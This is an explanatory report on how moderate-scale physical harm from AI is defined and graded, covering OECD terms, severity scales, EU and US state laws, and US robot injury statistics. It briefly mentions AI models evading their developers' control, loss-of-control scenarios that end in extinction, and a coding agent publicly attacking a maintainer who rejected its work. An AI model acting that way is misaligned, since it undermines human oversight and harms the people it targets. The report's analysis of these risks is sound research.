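# Moderate-scale physical harm from AI: how it is categorised and estimated

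## What lies between a minor AI failure and human extinction?

Moderate-scale physical harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is death, injury or material damage that an AI system causes or helps to cause, and from which society can recover. A robot that kills a warehouse worker is one example, and a control system that wrecked a chemical plant or left a region without electricity would be another. "Moderate-scale" has no agreed definition, but here it covers anything from one death to a few thousand, or from about $1 million to $100 billion of damage.

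A fatal accident in Goseong, a county in southern South Korea, marks the lower end of that range. In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant seized a man and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether the machine was working properly, according to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). Software controlled the robot, which only picked up boxes and put them on pallets. Industrial robots are common in South Korea, which had 1,000 for every 10,000 employees in 2021, the highest density in the world, according to industry figures in Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*.

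Human extinction would mean about eight billion deaths, almost ten orders of magnitude more than the single death at Goseong. A few thousand deaths, the top of the moderate range, is less than four orders of magnitude above that single death.

Industry has already produced accidents in the upper part of the range, and three of them serve as markers. AI caused none of them.

| Disaster | What happened | Deaths | Cost |
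|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, India, 1984 | Toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant | About 3,800 by an official count; other estimates exceed 15,000 | $470 million (legal settlement) |
| Deepwater Horizon, Gulf of Mexico, 2010 | An oil well blew out, destroyed the drilling rig and fouled the sea | 11 | About $65 billion (the oil company's total bill) |
| Beirut, Lebanon, 2020 | Ammonium nitrate exploded in a port warehouse | More than 200 | About $4 billion (physical damage) |

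The cost column mixes three measures. The Bhopal figure is what Union Carbide agreed to pay in 1989, which is a poor guide to what the victims lost; the Deepwater Horizon figure is BP's own tally; and the Beirut figure comes from a World Bank assessment in the weeks after the blast. Even allowing for these differences, the ranking by cost is the exact reverse of the ranking by deaths, so a scale of harm based on only one would put these events in the wrong order by the other. On the higher estimates, Bhopal's death toll also exceeds "a few thousand", so the upper boundary is approximate.

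### Hazards, incidents and disasters

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has proposed shared terms to help governments compare such events. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws on more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws, and divides events by whether harm has already happened. An *AI incident* is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. This includes harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

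Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, count as hazards. If an AI-controlled arm swings through the spot where a worker stood a second earlier, the event is a hazard, but it would have been an incident had the arm injured the worker. Incidents also include non-physical harms, such as copyright infringement and damage to a company's reputation, so a raw count of AI incidents does not measure how many people were injured or industrial plants wrecked.

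Two categories are more severe than a plain AI incident. A *serious AI incident* involves a death, serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment, a serious breach of rights, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. One death is enough, so the Goseong death would qualify if the robot counted as AI. The word "irreversible" makes the infrastructure clause hard to apply to blackouts, because engineers nearly always get a power grid running again. Read literally, the clause would exclude a week-long blackout, which would have to qualify through the deaths or property damage it caused.

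An *AI disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources". Perset and Aranda based this definition on those used by the United Nations disaster-risk office and the Red Cross, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. An explosion that kills forty people could therefore be a disaster in a town with one clinic but not in a large city whose hospitals can treat the injured. There is no higher category, so the same label covers the explosion in the town and the collapse of a civilisation. Numerical severity scales and legal thresholds only partly fill this gap.

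*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) turns this vocabulary into a reporting form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. Whoever files a report must choose a severity level, but may leave out the number of deaths and the economic loss.

All of these rungs grade severity, which is how bad a harm is if it happens. Likelihood is a separate matter, and risk depends on both. OECD's *Name it to tame it* illustrates this with a chemical plant: the risk of an explosion is greater if the plant stands in a densely populated area. The chance of the explosion may be no higher there than in a desert, but more people would die in it. The usual way to combine the two quantities is *expected loss*, which multiplies the size of each possible outcome (L) by its probability (p) and adds up the results:

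expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Suppose a plant has, each year, a 1-in-100 chance of an accident that kills one person and a 1-in-100,000 chance of an accident that kills a thousand. Each type adds 0.01 expected deaths a year, so half of the expected loss comes from an accident that would happen about once in 100,000 years. A manager who ran the plant for forty years would more likely than not see neither accident, so a clean record at one site is weak evidence about either probability.

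### Global and existential catastrophe

A *global catastrophe* is an event that kills a large share of humanity or does comparable damage worldwide. Authors set the threshold in different places, and no natural break in the numbers separates the categories of harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts a risk as catastrophic if it threatens widespread harm such as several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order. Four million deaths would be one person in two thousand, which is not a large share of humanity. Neither "moderate-scale" nor Chin's "catastrophic" clearly applies to events that kill between a few thousand and several million people, a range of about three orders of magnitude.

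The threshold for *existential catastrophe* is instead whether humanity could recover. In *Existential risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He contrasted it with "endurable" risks, from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade. He added that endurable does not mean acceptable.

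The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". As Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out, he uses "humanity" to include both the biological species and any new kinds of moral agent that humans might give rise to. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists three forms that such a catastrophe could take: extinction, an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia.

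Death tolls are useful for comparing accidents, but they do not determine whether an event is an existential catastrophe. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever end would be one, even though it might kill rather few people in its first year. A plague that killed half of humanity would not be one if the survivors could rebuild over some centuries. EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* similarly counts a collapse as existential only if it is both global and irreversible, and classes a global but reversible collapse as a global catastrophe.

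Why should permanence carry so much weight? Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that most of what such an event destroys lies in the future that would otherwise have followed, and only a small part in the event itself. She also finds that extinction makes a poor definition on its own. Humanity will die out at some point whatever happens, if only because of the physics of the universe, so what matters is dying out early; and a definition that mentions only extinction leaves out the permanent tyranny. One alternative that she examines is to measure an event by how much it lowers the expected value of humanity's future, V, with immediate extinction as the yardstick:

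V(before) − V(after) > α × [V(before) − V(extinction)]

Here α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would work and that 50% would also be reasonable. A chemical disaster that kills 4,000 people falls far short of either threshold, unless it leads to a much larger catastrophe.

The definition is hard to apply because nobody living through a catastrophe can be certain that it is permanent. A regime that looks unbreakable may fall within ten years. The definition also assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves notes that this is not clearly supported by some theories of population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with how many people should exist and how well off they should be. These disputes matter less for moderate-scale harm, because we don't need a theory of the far future to judge whether the people of Bhopal suffered a great wrong.

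### What the word "AI" covers

People use "AI" for at least three kinds of system, and they fail in different ways.

*Pre-programmed machines* follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. The Goseong robot seems to have been one. "It wasn't an advanced, artificial intelligence-powered robot," said Kang Jin-gi, who led investigations at the local police station. When such a machine hurts someone, an investigator can usually find the rule it was following, and the cause tends to be a situation the rule didn't cover.

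*Machines with learned perception or control* get some of their behaviour from training on examples. They include self-driving cars that recognise pedestrians and robot arms that have learned to grip objects of many shapes. No engineer wrote down what a pedestrian looks like, so an error on an unfamiliar scene may not come from a faulty line of code. The OECD's reporting framework gives the example of a car that causes a collision because it misinterprets road signals.

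*Frontier models acting as agents* are the newest kind. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and an agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools or machines rather than only producing text. Suppose a company connects such a model to a plant's control software and instructs it to raise output. The model chooses its own steps, and harm could come from a sequence of commands that were each permissible but that nobody had foreseen in combination. Perset and Aranda's definitions already allow for incidents that arise when several such agents interact.

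Real installations mix the three, and a frontier model may well end up controlling a pre-programmed arm. The distinction still matters because safety engineers can learn a good deal about machines that repeat fixed movements from the accident records of similar machines, but those records are a much weaker guide to a system that plans.

### Whether AI "caused" an accident

Two incompatible accounts of the death in Goseong appeared within days, even though the robot was simple. The day after the death, The Korea Times (2023) carried a news-agency report, attributed to the police, that the robot appeared to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box. A day later a police official rejected this, saying, "It's clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box." He explained that the robot's sensors scanned for boxes and that security video indicated the man had approached holding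 one, which had probably triggered the arm. The police now thought human error more likely, but were still checking the robot for defects.

Both accounts were preliminary, and in both, nothing stopped the arm when a person was in its way. They differ on whether the robot misperceived a person or responded to a box as its designers intended. Whether the failure to stop is seen as the fault of the robot, its designers, the plant's layout or the man depends partly on which of these one examines.

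A better-documented death from 2015 shows the same difficulty more clearly. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe it in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, and safety investigators in the US state of Washington examined it. A driverless forklift at a water bottling company stopped and sounded its alarm because its sensors had detected an object. A 45-year-old dock coordinator went to clear it without pressing the emergency stop, and the investigators believe he pulled away a piece of plastic caught on the forks. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the sensor's field. Once the obstruction was gone, the forklift automatically resumed work, as designed, and the forks came down on him.

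Under a common test of causation, a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Several factors meet that test here. The man would have lived if he had pressed the emergency stop, if the sensor had covered the space under the forks, or if the vehicle had waited for a human command before restarting. The investigators recommended only that employers put the manufacturer's safety requirements into written procedures, train workers in them, and check that workers comply. This is sensible advice that employers could act on at once, but an engineer might reasonably have addressed the automatic restart first.

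Under the OECD framework, whoever files a report may select several links between the AI system and the harm. Perset and colleagues list direct links, where the AI system is the main cause, contributes to the harm, or fails to act when it should have, and indirect links, such as overreliance, deliberate misuse, and errors by developers, operators or users. If the forklift were treated as an AI system, "contributing factor" and "human error" would both fit.

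It can be hard to tell whether an AI program contributed to an accident or was merely in use where it happened. Suppose a corroded pipe bursts at a refinery where an AI program schedules maintenance. The program contributed if it had postponed the pipe's inspection, but not if it had only ordered spare parts. An investigator would need the program's logs to find out which it did, and some idea of what a human planner or an older program would have done, because a postponement that any competent planner would have made is weak evidence against the AI.

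Few records give much detail about how a machine contributed to an injury. Schoonover and colleagues report that the United States has no standard codes for robot-related injuries, and that its injury data systems do not record in detail how a robot came to hurt someone. Any total of people killed or injured by AI therefore depends heavily on who classified the cases, and on whether they counted only cases where AI was the sole cause, cases where it contributed, or every case where a machine was present.

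## How are AI harms graded by size?

Researchers, legislators and AI companies have all drawn lines between small and large harms, and a hypothetical accident makes those lines easier to compare. A chemical company installs a controller that has learned from plant data how to raise output by adjusting temperatures and flows. The controller lets a reactor overheat, and the resulting explosion kills 12 people, seriously injures 30 and causes $400 million of damage. Nobody intended the explosion, and the operators could have switched the controller off if they had noticed the problem in time. Investigators agree that the controller's error was a main cause, so there is no dispute like the one that followed the death in Goseong.

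This accident ranks as "severe" on one scale, one step below the top. On another it is at most a "deviation", which also includes mere inconvenience. Three US state laws on catastrophic AI risk would not cover it. The schemes differ partly because they serve different purposes. A researcher who sorts past incidents needs a category for every one of them, while a legislature that sets duties for a handful of companies may care only about the worst outcomes.

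### Five levels, from negligible to catastrophic

The research group MIT FutureTech used a five-level scale in a survey that asked specialists to forecast AI harms. It based the scale partly on work by the researcher Simon Mylius and on a list of harm types from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The scale covers ten types of harm, including physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss and loss of privacy. It uses the same bands for property damage and direct financial loss.

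| Level | Deaths and injuries | Property damage, or direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

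Level 4 covers events that kill from about a hundred to a million people, a factor of 10,000, while its monetary range spans a factor of 100. The Beirut explosion, which killed more than 200 people, and a disaster that killed 900,000 would both be rated level 4. Moderate-scale harm covers level 3 and the bottom of level 4, so a rating of 4 alone does not show whether an event was moderate in scale.

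The money bands also have a gap between level 4, which stops at $10 billion, and level 5, which starts at $100 billion. This looks like a drafting error, since every other money band begins where the one below it ends, but it removes an order of magnitude from the top of the moderate range. The Deepwater Horizon blowout, which cost BP about $65 billion, falls in this gap. A rater would have to round it down to "severe" or up to "catastrophic", which also includes human extinction.

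The scale describes infrastructure harm in words, without numerical thresholds. Level 3 covers "widespread regional disruption to critical service failure", and level 4 covers "regional to national infrastructure collapse". A week-long power cut across a region could plausibly fit either level.

When an event caused several types of harm, the specialists had to use the highest level that applied. The plant explosion is level 3 by deaths and level 4 by property damage, so it counts as level 4. This rule can produce odd rankings. A warehouse fire that hurts nobody and destroys $101 million of stock is level 4, while an explosion that kills 99 people and does $50 million of damage is level 3.

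### Rating past incidents with a language model

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, holds too many reports for a few people to rate by hand. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to rate them. The model first summarises the reports on an incident, lists the harms they mention and assigns the incident to categories of risk. It then rates the severity of each harm from 1 to 5 in a separate step. For this rating it is given only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had led it to misclassify some incidents. The tool stores a short justification for every decision, so a person can look up why an incident received its rating.

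Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents may have severity ratings one or two points away from those a human would give. Mylius found that these differences were more common for harms rated from the wording of reports than for harms with numbers attached, which is mildly reassuring for death counts. But a one-point error in physical harm can be the difference between a broken arm and a death, and a two-point error in property damage can be a factor of 10,000. Mylius advised readers to treat patterns in the data as illustrative.

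The tool has since grown into the AI Incident Tracker, run by the company Arcola AI. According to its *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker now rates 13 types of harm, after adding psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know and believe) and the sexual exploitation of children. Arcola AI reports that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The company has not yet published the supporting study, and matching that level of agreement is a modest standard if experts often disagree.

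The tracker rates each type of harm separately, so the plant explosion would appear once as a level 3 physical harm and again as a level 4 property harm. Adding up the categories would count it twice. The "negligible" level, level 1, includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a biased hiring program that injured no one would be a level 1 physical harm. The number of level 1 incidents therefore can't be used to count minor injuries, and only levels 2 and above show that somebody was physically hurt.

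No rating method can make up for missing reports. The AI Incident Tracker warns of sampling bias because members of the public and specialists send reports to the database voluntarily. A robot arm that breaks a technician's wrist may never reach the database. An explosion that kills 12 people will reach the newspapers, but the first articles may not mention that a learned controller was involved.

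### The European Union's "serious incident"

European law sets a much lower threshold. Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines a serious incident in almost the same terms as the OECD. A death or serious harm to a person's health is enough. The other grounds are also property, the environment, critical infrastructure and rights, but the rights are specifically fundamental rights under EU law. The plant explosion and an accident that killed 5,000 people would both be classed as serious incidents.

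Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline ranges from two to fifteen days, depending on the type and severity of the incident (Jones Walker, 2025), and is ten days for a death. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 and invited comments until that November (*AI Act*, 2025).

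It is doubtful that anyone would have to report the explosion today, because nobody yet seems clearly subject to the reporting duty. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026). But it binds only providers of "high-risk" systems, and in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as safety components in the electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

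The plant's controller would probably belong to the group with the later date, if it belongs to either. AI inside a regulated product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside body's approval. The amended Act's definition of a safety component excludes systems used solely for purposes such as optimising performance, which is how a company would describe a controller that raises output. But the Act still counts a system as a safety component if its failure "would endanger health and safety", and this covers a controller that can overheat a reactor.

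Reporting rules also depend on the type of equipment. The European Union moved machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act's main requirements apply directly, so Article 73 will not cover AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements, including rules on reporting incidents, to the separate EU regulation on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028. Pressure equipment remains in that group, so the same software error could fall under one reporting regime in a robotic packing line and another in a pressurised reactor.

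Older controllers may be exempt from both. If a type and model was on the market before the rules start to apply, companies can keep selling and using it without meeting them, as long as they do not significantly change its design. Industrial plants keep equipment for decades, so this exemption could matter for a long time.

### "Catastrophic risk" in three US states

California, New York and Illinois chose a far higher threshold. Under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion of damage to property, which includes intangible property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the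 model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The plant explosion, with 42 people killed or seriously injured and $400 million of damage, is too small to meet SB 53's definition. An explosion ten times larger would not meet it either, because SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a controller trained on one plant's data would use a tiny fraction of that. Even if a frontier model had been running the plant as an agent and the explosion had killed 500 people, the accident would not qualify, because the definition's list of conduct does not cover an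 unintentional mistake by a model that the operators could have switched off. A human engineer who made the same mistake might be charged with negligent homicide, but the list includes only murder and assault.

California has a second, lower threshold. Frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One type of critical safety incident is the loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury to even one person. The statute does not define "loss of control", so lawyers could disagree about whether it covers a model that ignored an operator's command for thirty seconds before an explosion. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised yearly summaries of the incidents it has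 reviewed.

New York and Illinois adopted nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk that California chose in 2025, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. New York's definition is in its amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois lawmakers sent SB 315 to the governor in June 2026 with the same starting date, although its requirement for published safety frameworks begins a year later. The Illinois bill shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It also requires a yearly independent audit of large developers, which neither California nor New York does. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the three laws together work much like a national standard, because developers release the same models in every state.

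### Severe harm and loss of control

OpenAI's threshold is higher still. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tracks in its models and what safeguards they require. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The damage from the plant explosion is well under a hundredth of that dollar threshold, and nearly all moderate-scale harm falls below the definition. OpenAI uses the definition to choose which dangers to prepare for, so its other policies may still address smaller harms.

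Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in the *Loss of Control Playbook* from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade a narrower class of events, those in which people lose control of an AI system. They found that existing definitions of loss of control disagree on basic points, such as whether anyone could regain control afterwards, and proposed three degrees instead:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
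- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

To place the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of AI systems escaping control, of which 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then converted each estimate in dollars, D, to a position between 0 and 100 on a logarithmic scale, with $550 trillion at the top:

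position = 100 × log₁₀(D) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, or 62 on this scale. The plant explosion, at $400 million, scores 58, so it is a Deviation if it counts as a loss of control at all.

That result depends on which official figure is used. Stix and colleagues based their threshold on a 2011 US government assessment that set minimum losses for events of national importance. They used the $1 billion minimum for cyberattacks on data and adjusted it for inflation. The minimum for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million, or about $140 million after the same adjustment. An exploding chemical plant is much more like these physical disasters than a data breach, and it would count as Bounded if the lower figure were used. The report does not describe any of its boundaries as exact.

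The method has another weakness for accidents like this one. Severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop) are supposed to be separate axes, but the researchers used the same dollar estimate for both. A one-second explosion and a month-long blackout would therefore score the same on both axes if they cost the same.

The least damaging of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, so none is a Deviation. Four end in human extinction. The requirement for concrete detail may have filtered out some smaller cases, but the pattern suggests that writers on loss of control have given little thought to accidents on the scale of a single factory. Bounded loss of control covers everything from $1.4 billion in damage to just short of extinction. It has the same drawback as level 4 of the five-level scale, because it puts a bad regional blackout in the same category as a pandemic that kills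 hundreds of millions.

### How much money equals one life?

A threshold that can be met by either casualties or financial damage implies an exchange rate between them. SB 53 treats $1 billion of damage as being as serious as 50 people killed or seriously injured, which implies $20 million per person. This rate varies widely between schemes.

| Threshold | People | Money | Implied rate per person | Does the plant explosion reach it? |
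|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-level scale, level 3 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Five-level scale, level 4 | About 100 | $100 million | $1 million | By damage only |
| Five-level scale, level 5 | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 | No |
| Catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million | No |
| OpenAI's severe harm | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million | No |

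US agencies already use an official dollar figure, the *value of a statistical life*, to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $13 million. The US Department of Transportation has used a little over $13 million in recent years. The figure is an average for small risks spread over many people, not the price of a particular person's life.

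At the official value of $13 million per death, a million deaths come to $13 trillion, but the top level of the five-level scale gives the same grade to a loss of $100 billion. That implies a rate of $100,000 per death, about 1/130 of the official figure, so this level gives property far more weight than the official value does. The implied rate is about one and a half times the official one in SB 53 and about eight times in OpenAI's definition, so under both, human casualties meet the threshold sooner than property damage of the same official value. SB 53 gives casualties more weight than its rate alone implies, because it counts a serious injury the same as a death, while agencies value most injuries well below a death.

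Apollo's $1.4 billion threshold counts only economic damage, but the explosion would still be a Deviation if casualties were included. Applying the official figure of $13 million to each of the 12 dead and, generously, to each of the 30 injured adds $546 million to the $400 million for the plant, for a total of $946 million.

These rates may not mean anything. The two thresholds in SB 53 may simply be round numbers that both sounded catastrophic, and nobody who applies the law has to weigh lives against dollars, since meeting either threshold is enough. Mylius says he does not claim that a given level is equally bad across different types of harm. The levels show relative severity within one type, so a level 4 property loss is worse than a level 3 property loss but not necessarily worse than 99 deaths.

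Mylius's caveat is enough when the categories are kept separate, as they are in the tracker, but the MIT FutureTech survey combined them. Its instruction to use the highest level ranks level 4 in one category above level 3 in another, a comparison Mylius declined to make. If a group of specialists expects "severe" harm, that word alone therefore doesn't show whether they meant deaths or financial losses.

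### Harms that fall below the threshold

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines how well criteria of this sort pick out the incidents that deserve attention. The researchers wrote a framework with eight criteria and applied it to ten incidents, in the style of a cybersecurity tabletop exercise. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, whether the harm reaches level 4 on the five-level scale, and whether it crosses borders. The framework classifies each incident as "escalate" (it needs international coordination), "alert" (it warrants shared information or support) or "discard" (it needs no international response). The researchers then changed details of each incident to see when its classification would change.

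Five of the ten came out as "escalate":

- a cyber-espionage campaign by a group linked to China, which used Anthropic's Claude Code
- the mass production of sexualised fake images with the chatbot Grok
- psychological harm among chatbot users
- a propaganda campaign funded by Russian military intelligence
- a network of websites that fed pro-Kremlin disinformation into AI training data

The framework classed an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, as an "alert". It gave the same label to a coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. It excluded an alleged ricin plot in India, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. These three exclusions were based on causation or military exemptions, not on the amount of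 harm.

The framework worked well for sudden, severe incidents with a clear chain of events but was harder to apply to harm that builds up from many small cases. The fake images and the psychological harm each scored level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, and the scale has no way to combine scores across categories. They passed only because another criterion let the researchers group related incidents and rate them together.

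Gomez and colleagues also argue that SB 53's thresholds leave out harms of "moderate but real severity". Their example is a hypothetical breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but falls short of both 50 casualties and $1 billion. The ten incidents do little to test this claim about the law's wording, because the researchers assessed them with their own framework, and they include neither the breach nor any industrial accident. The researchers also don't mention California's lower threshold for loss of control, which would cover some moderate physical harm. The plant explosion still supports their argument, since it kills 12 people and falls below the catastrophic threshold on every criterion.

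Their objection to SB 53's phrase "a single incident" is stronger for industrial harm. Suppose the company had installed the same controller at three plants, and the same error destroyed all of them within a month. Together, the explosions would have killed or seriously injured 126 people and caused $1.2 billion of damage, exceeding both of SB 53's limits, but no single explosion would have reached either. The law has no rule for adding them up, although one could argue that a shared software fault makes them one incident. The EU's rules for financial firms do require a firm to combine computer failures that have the same root cause.

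Gomez's own framework might not handle a single explosion any better. The $400 million of damage reaches level 4, but "escalate" also requires the harm to spread across borders, and an explosion at one plant would normally affect only one country. The explosion would probably be classed as "discard", or as "alert" if plants elsewhere ran the same software.

### Reasons to set the threshold high

California's legislature gave its reasons for setting such a high threshold in the findings at the start of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces them. It wanted to learn of serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It accepted that weaker models might also become dangerous and that this might require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and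 a frontier developer, but that duty does not cover the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

Other regulators also cover industrial accidents. Workplace-safety inspectors would investigate the plant explosion whether or not software was to blame, and the victims could sue. A law on frontier AI adds the most where no existing authority has oversight, such as when a model helps someone build a weapon.

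Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf", where people call every malfunction a loss of control and officials may come to dismiss the whole idea as speculation. Gomez and colleagues see a similar problem with harms that never stop, because nobody can use a trigger that is always on to decide when to act. They also grant that SB 53's numbers are clear, whereas the EU's "serious harm to a person's health" gives a developer nothing to measure.

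These arguments are strongest for expensive duties, such as writing a safety framework and paying for audits, and weaker for a duty to report, which requires a form and a few days' work. Very large accidents are rare, so an authority that heard only about those would have almost nothing to learn from. A threshold can be precise without being high. According to Gomez and colleagues, the criteria in European financial rules include a failure that lasts more than 24 hours, affects 100,000 clients or costs more than €100,000.

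Workplace inspectors would establish how the reactor in the hypothetical plant overheated, but US injury records have no standard way to show a robot's part in an accident, and they could miss a learned controller's part too. California's low threshold for loss of control applies only to frontier models, so if the plant's controller were an ordinary one, the state would count the 12 deaths in its industrial accident records but not in its AI records.

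## How many people have robots and self-driving vehicles hurt?

Layne (2023) identified 41 robot-related deaths in US workplaces between 1992 and 2017, or about three every two years. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* used data from the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a federal count of deaths from injuries at work. Most of the deaths seem to have involved traditional industrial robots, which follow programmed movements, so the figure is weak evidence of how much harm AI systems have caused. But few other records cover decades of people working beside machines that move by themselves.

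The census had no separate code for robots, and a surgical robot shared a code with many other kinds of medical equipment. So Layne, who works at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research body, searched the written description of each death for words such as "robot", "driverless", "laser guided" and "cobot" (a robot designed to work beside people). He then read the matches to confirm that a robot was involved. A fatal fall while repairing a robot would count, but not the death of someone who usually worked with robots and was killed in an unrelated accident.

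Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the 41 deaths and mobile ones for seven. In 32 cases the robot struck or trapped the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance, and where the description gave the task, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. This pattern makes sense because a cage keeps people away from a robot in normal operation, but somebody has to enter the cage when the robot stops working.

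The share of deaths linked to maintenance rose from 42% in 1992–2004 to 73% in 2005–2017. The rise may be due to more detailed records rather than more dangerous maintenance, because the census allowed longer descriptions in later years. Earlier descriptions may have left out what the person was doing.

NIOSH had earlier published a higher total, 61 deaths for 1992–2015, when it opened a research centre for workplace robots (NIOSH 2017). According to the trade magazine ISHN, that figure also came from keyword searches of the census. Layne covered all of those years and two more, so at least 20 of the 61 deaths must be missing from his list. NIOSH didn't explain its method in the announcement, and Layne doesn't discuss the discrepancy. Most likely, the earlier search used broader terms or accepted cases that Layne rejected after reading them.

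Layne suspects that his total is too low, because some descriptions lacked detail and he did not search for words such as "manipulator". The deaths have continued since 2017. A search for "robot" in the *Accident Search Results* of OSHA, the federal workplace-safety regulator, returns a February 2024 case in which a robot arm crushed a worker's chest. It also returns an employee who died of natural causes in 2023, so someone has to read each case.

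### Amputations, fractures and sprains

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, but records of them are no more complete. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot-related accidents between 2015 and 2022 in reports to OSHA. Employers must send these reports when an accident puts a worker in hospital or causes an amputation or the loss of an eye. Of the 77 accidents, 54 involved stationary robots and led to 66 injuries, most often an amputated finger or broken bones in the head or torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and led to 27 injuries, mostly broken bones in the legs and feet.

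These injuries suggest different remedies. A sensor that detects a person at the entrance to a robot's cage may not detect a hand inside a gripper, so Sanders and colleagues recommend systems that can recognise individual limbs and fingers. Their total leaves out many accidents, because the federal reports do not cover states that run their own workplace-safety agencies. Michigan, one of those states, had six of the deaths on Layne's list, a number matched only by Ohio.

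The largest collection of cases comes from Ohio's workers' compensation system, the insurance that pays for injuries at work. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers independently read 2,399 possible claims and accepted 1,076 as robot-related. Only one was for a death, and 85% involved medical care alone or no more than a week off work.

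The 1,076 claims cost $8.3 million over twenty years, about half of it for six workers who could never return to any job. That total is near the bottom of the moderate range. A single accident like the chemical plant explosion in the previous section, with $400 million of damage, would cost almost fifty times as much.

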